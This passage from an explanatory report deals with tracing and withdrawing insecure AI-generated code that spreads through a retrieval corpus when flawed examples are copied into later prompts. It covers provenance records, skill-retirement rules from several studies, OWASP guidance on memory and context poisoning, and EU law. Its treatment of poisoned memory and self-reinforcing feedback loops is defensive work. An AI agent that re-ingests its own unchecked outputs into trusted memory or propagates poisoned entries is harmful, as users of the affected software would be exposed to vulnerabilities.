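To find the copies, the company needs a provenance record for each entry. The record should include who requested and approved the code, which model version wrote it, which entries were in the prompt, which checks it passed and where the company uses it. This table shows part of the record for five download functions, with the result of a new test for the path check. All five had passed their original functional tests.

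| Function | Model | Download examples in prompt | Path check | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | A | None | Missing | Reports page |
| Invoices | A | Reports | Missing | Invoice page |
| Logos | B | Reports | Present | Staff page |
| Contracts | B | Invoices | Missing | Contracts page, partner site |
| Manuals | B | None | Missing | Support page |

Let $S_0$ contain the entry known to be bad, and let $P(e)$ be the entries that were in the prompt when the generator wrote entry $e$. Each round of the search adds the entries written with a suspect in the prompt:

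$$S_{i+1}=S_i\cup\{e:P(e)\cap S_i\neq\varnothing\}$$

The search starts from Reports. The first round adds Invoices and Logos, the second adds Contracts, and the third adds nothing. The company can immediately hide all four from retrieval, which is easy to undo, and then test each with a hostile file name. Logos passes and can return to retrieval. The other three stay hidden, and the last column lists the four places that need repairs. The repairs also protect future code, since agents can copy from live pages.

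This search misses Manuals, which has the same flaw but had no download function in its prompt. The generator may have introduced the mistake itself or reproduced it from its training data. The company therefore also needs to run the new test on every download function. The model version is useful because if model B often leaves out the check without a bad example in its prompt, withdrawing entries won't solve the problem.

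Withdrawing an entry should leave its record in place. If the company had erased the record for Invoices, nothing would connect Contracts to Reports. If a loop overwrites its entries, the record also has to identify the exact version that was in the prompt. And if the company has fine-tuned a model on the corpus, it needs a list of the entries used.

### Exposure is not proof of copying

The record for Logos shows that the generator received the flawed function, but not whether it copied the flaw. Counting every entry generated from a prompt with flawed code as a descendant can quickly make the search too broad. If 10% of a corpus descends from a bad entry and the system picks five entries at random for each prompt, the chance that a prompt includes at least one descendant is $1-0.9^5$, or 41%. Entries generated from those prompts would then count as descendants too, and eventually most of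 the corpus would be suspect.

The copy rate $c$ and the baseline $b$, which were 70 and 30 per cent in the earlier illustration, give a rough idea of how many flaws came from the example. If the example never prevents the flaw, the share of flawed functions that owe it to the example is

$$\frac{c-b}{c}=\frac{0.7-0.3}{0.7}\approx 57\%$$

Even with good estimates of both rates, the company couldn't tell which flawed functions make up that 57 per cent. Identical variable names or an unusual order of steps would suggest that a particular function was copied, but functions that do the same job often look alike even when neither was copied from the other.

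An experiment can measure an entry's average effect more reliably than usage records can. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe TrackRL, which trains a model while building a library of skills. The model makes several attempts at each task, and the system randomly includes or withholds each retrieved skill. Comparing the success rates with and without a skill shows how much it helped. Because the system makes a separate random choice for each skill, a useless skill doesn't get credit just for appearing alongside a good one.

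TrackRL measures task success, but the company could use the same method for security. It could generate the same download page many times, with and without the suspect function in the prompt, and count how often the path check is missing.

The records can also miss copying. An agent may have opened a project file that the retrieval system never logged, or a developer may have pasted code into the request. A useful record includes everything the agent read, though even that won't identify code the model reproduces from its training data. This uncertainty matters when deciding which entries to withdraw and who made the mistake, but repairs don't depend on it, because a page with the flaw needs fixing wherever the flaw came from.

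### Removing entries that have stopped helping

A corpus also needs routine rules for deleting entries that nobody uses or that give poor results, since most removals won't follow a security incident. Xiong and colleagues tested two such rules on their three agents. The usage-based rule deletes a record if the agent has rarely retrieved it during a set period. The performance-based rule deletes a record if the agent has retrieved it more than a minimum number of times and its average score across those tasks is too low.

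The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of stored records in brackets. In these runs, the researchers used the known correct answers both to decide what to store and to score the records.

| Deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Usage-based | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
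| Performance-based | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Both | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

The usage-based rule shrank the memories by 60 to 83 per cent and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. The performance-based rule removed fewer records but improved all three agents. Under the published formula for combining the rules, a record is deleted only if it fails both tests. That can't be quite right, because it would leave more records than either rule alone, but the combined rule left fewer. The system presumably deleted records that failed either test.

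The performance-based rule depends heavily on accurate scores. When a language model decided what to store and supplied the scores, the rule lowered CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent and AgentDriver's from 37.0 to 34.0 per cent. It raised EHRAgent's accuracy slightly, from 31.4 to 32.0 per cent. Xiong and colleagues explain that the model sometimes misjudged results, so the rule could delete useful records.

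They also found that when the scores were accurate, the performance-based rule tended to remove EHRAgent records that matched the new question but that the agent hadn't followed closely. The download function is the opposite case, because the generator follows it closely and the result passes its tests.

Newer systems keep a running score for each skill. *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that retires a skill when its score or its support from a reviewing model falls too low. The retired skill goes into a "graveyard", and no new skill can use its name. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 got 56.5 per cent right with the full system and 50.4 per cent without the graveyard. Blocking a retired skill's name wouldn't stop the invoice function, because it has a different name.

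TrackRL compares each new skill with those it has removed as harmful and rejects close matches, which would make it harder for a renamed copy to get back in. With code, the filter might also reject the repaired download function, because it would look almost the same as the vulnerable one. TrackRL removes a skill as harmful only when strong evidence shows that it lowers the success rate, but it can also retire a skill that the model no longer needs. On household tasks in a text-based game, the trained model succeeded 78.1 per cent of the time with the full system and 71.9 per cent when skills could never be removed.

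*SKILLFORGE* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes each skill as on trial, active, stable or retired. A skill's score is the success rate of the tasks for which the system retrieved it. The full system did better than a version that never retired skills during training, by 1.0 percentage point on household tasks, 2.5 on shopping tasks and 0.8 on questions that required a search. Each version had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

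The finding that 57.2 per cent of retired skills had once been rated stable is more useful for a company's corpus, because it shows that a good record doesn't justify keeping an entry forever. The model was learning throughout the experiment, and some skills that had helped it early on later hindered it. A company that uses a fixed model won't see this effect until it replaces the model, at which point it should reassess its entries.

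All of these rules judge entries by task success or frequency of use, so an entry can be useful, popular and insecure. SELM updates a skill's score $u$ after each batch of tasks using the average result $\bar r$:

$$u_{\text{new}}=0.6\,u+0.4\,\bar r$$

If the download function starts with a score of 0.5 and every download succeeds, its score rises to 0.7 after one batch and 0.82 after two, so the system retrieves it more often. A usage-based rule could delete a safer version that the system rarely retrieves. The company must therefore withdraw any entry with a confirmed vulnerability, whatever its score. It should also rerun its security tests on old entries whenever it adds a new test.

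### Voluntary guidance

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, December 2025) gives the most direct advice on learning loops. Its category ASI06 covers memory and context poisoning. Under the guidelines for this category, quoted in Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, developers should scan new memories before saving them, record their sources and watch for suspicious changes. They should also "Prevent automatic re-ingestion of an agent's own generated outputs into trusted memory".

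This rules out a loop that stores everything its tests accept and immediately uses it as an example. The word "automatic" seems to allow a quarantine with human review. The guideline is hard to follow completely. Velida applied it to a health-tracking assistant that never stores raw results from its tools and can't change its own instructions. But when a user reopens an old conversation, the assistant's earlier answers go back into the prompt, including any mistakes.

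In its skills draft, OWASP asks companies to keep an inventory of installed skills, with each skill's version, installation date, installer and last scan. It also asks them to require approval before installation and to have a formal process for withdrawing skills. The draft proposes a standard description file with fields for the author, permissions, scan result and a hash (a short code computed from the skill's contents), but no field for the entries a skill was derived from. A company that followed the draft could find every installed copy of the reports function but would have no link from it to the invoice function.

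Government guidance covers parts of the problem. In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published advice on secure development for generative AI. The advice doesn't distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, because NIST assumes that developers will check all code for vulnerabilities before using it. NIST also recommends tracking the origin of training data and checking the data for poisoning. Its general framework for secure software advises developers who find a vulnerability to look for similar ones, which would lead the company to the Manuals function. In 2025, US and allied security agencies recommended provenance records, hashes and signatures for data used to train or run AI systems. Official advice on agents is less developed. OWASP interprets a US government request for information in January 2026 as an admission that companies don't yet have a settled way to manage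 agent security.

SLSA, a standard for software provenance, records how a build system turned source code into a finished program. That helps the company find the release that contains the invoice function. It doesn't normally record which examples the generator read before writing the code, and it doesn't certify that the code is secure.

All of this guidance is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. Of these texts, only ASI06 directly addresses an agent's output returning to a store that the agent later trusts.

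### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating such a loop. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must deal with any such feedback loops. The article also requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate. But these duties don't apply yet, and an ordinary coding assistant isn't a high-risk system. It is also unclear whether the Act would count a fixed model with a growing corpus as one that "continues to learn".

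Other laws apply to the finished software, whoever or whatever wrote it. If the invoices contain personal data about people in the EU, data protection law requires the company to secure them. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also document their products' components and fix vulnerabilities without delay. The Act generally doesn't cover a website by itself, but it can cover online services that a product needs in order to work.

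New product liability rules apply to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and let people claim compensation from the manufacturer when a defect causes certain kinds of harm, including injury and property damage. None of these laws requires a company to record which stored examples led to a piece of code, but a company without such records would find it harder to fix every copy of a flaw quickly.

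### Who answers for an entry

OWASP divides responsibility for marketplace skills among three groups. Publishers should sign, document and maintain their skills. Marketplaces should verify publishers, scan skills and quickly remove malicious ones. Users should install skills only from trusted publishers, check what each skill is allowed to do and regularly review what they have installed.

A company's own corpus needs a similar division of duties, because the generator can't take responsibility for what it writes. It makes sense to give each duty to whoever has the information to carry it out. The approver knows which checks the code passed, and should be responsible for those checks and for recording the conditions under which the code is safe. The corpus owner can see which entries were derived from which, so the owner should withdraw everything derived from a bad entry and warn the teams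 that use it. The team that reuses an entry knows where the new code will run and has to test it there. A marketplace that removes a skill should also warn people who have already installed it.

The download function was safe behind a fixed menu. If the approver recorded that it must be given only names from the menu, and the website team ignored the note, the mistake is the website team's. If the approver didn't record the condition, they share the responsibility. If the note was lost when the function was stored in the corpus, the corpus owner shares the responsibility. The company remains responsible to its customers for the page, whatever it decides internally.

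These duties should belong to a role or a team, because people leave. OWASP describes a skill that stays active and keeps its access to a former employee's accounts because nobody removed it when the employee left. The download function should also belong to a role or a team, or a warning about the path check may go to someone who has left.
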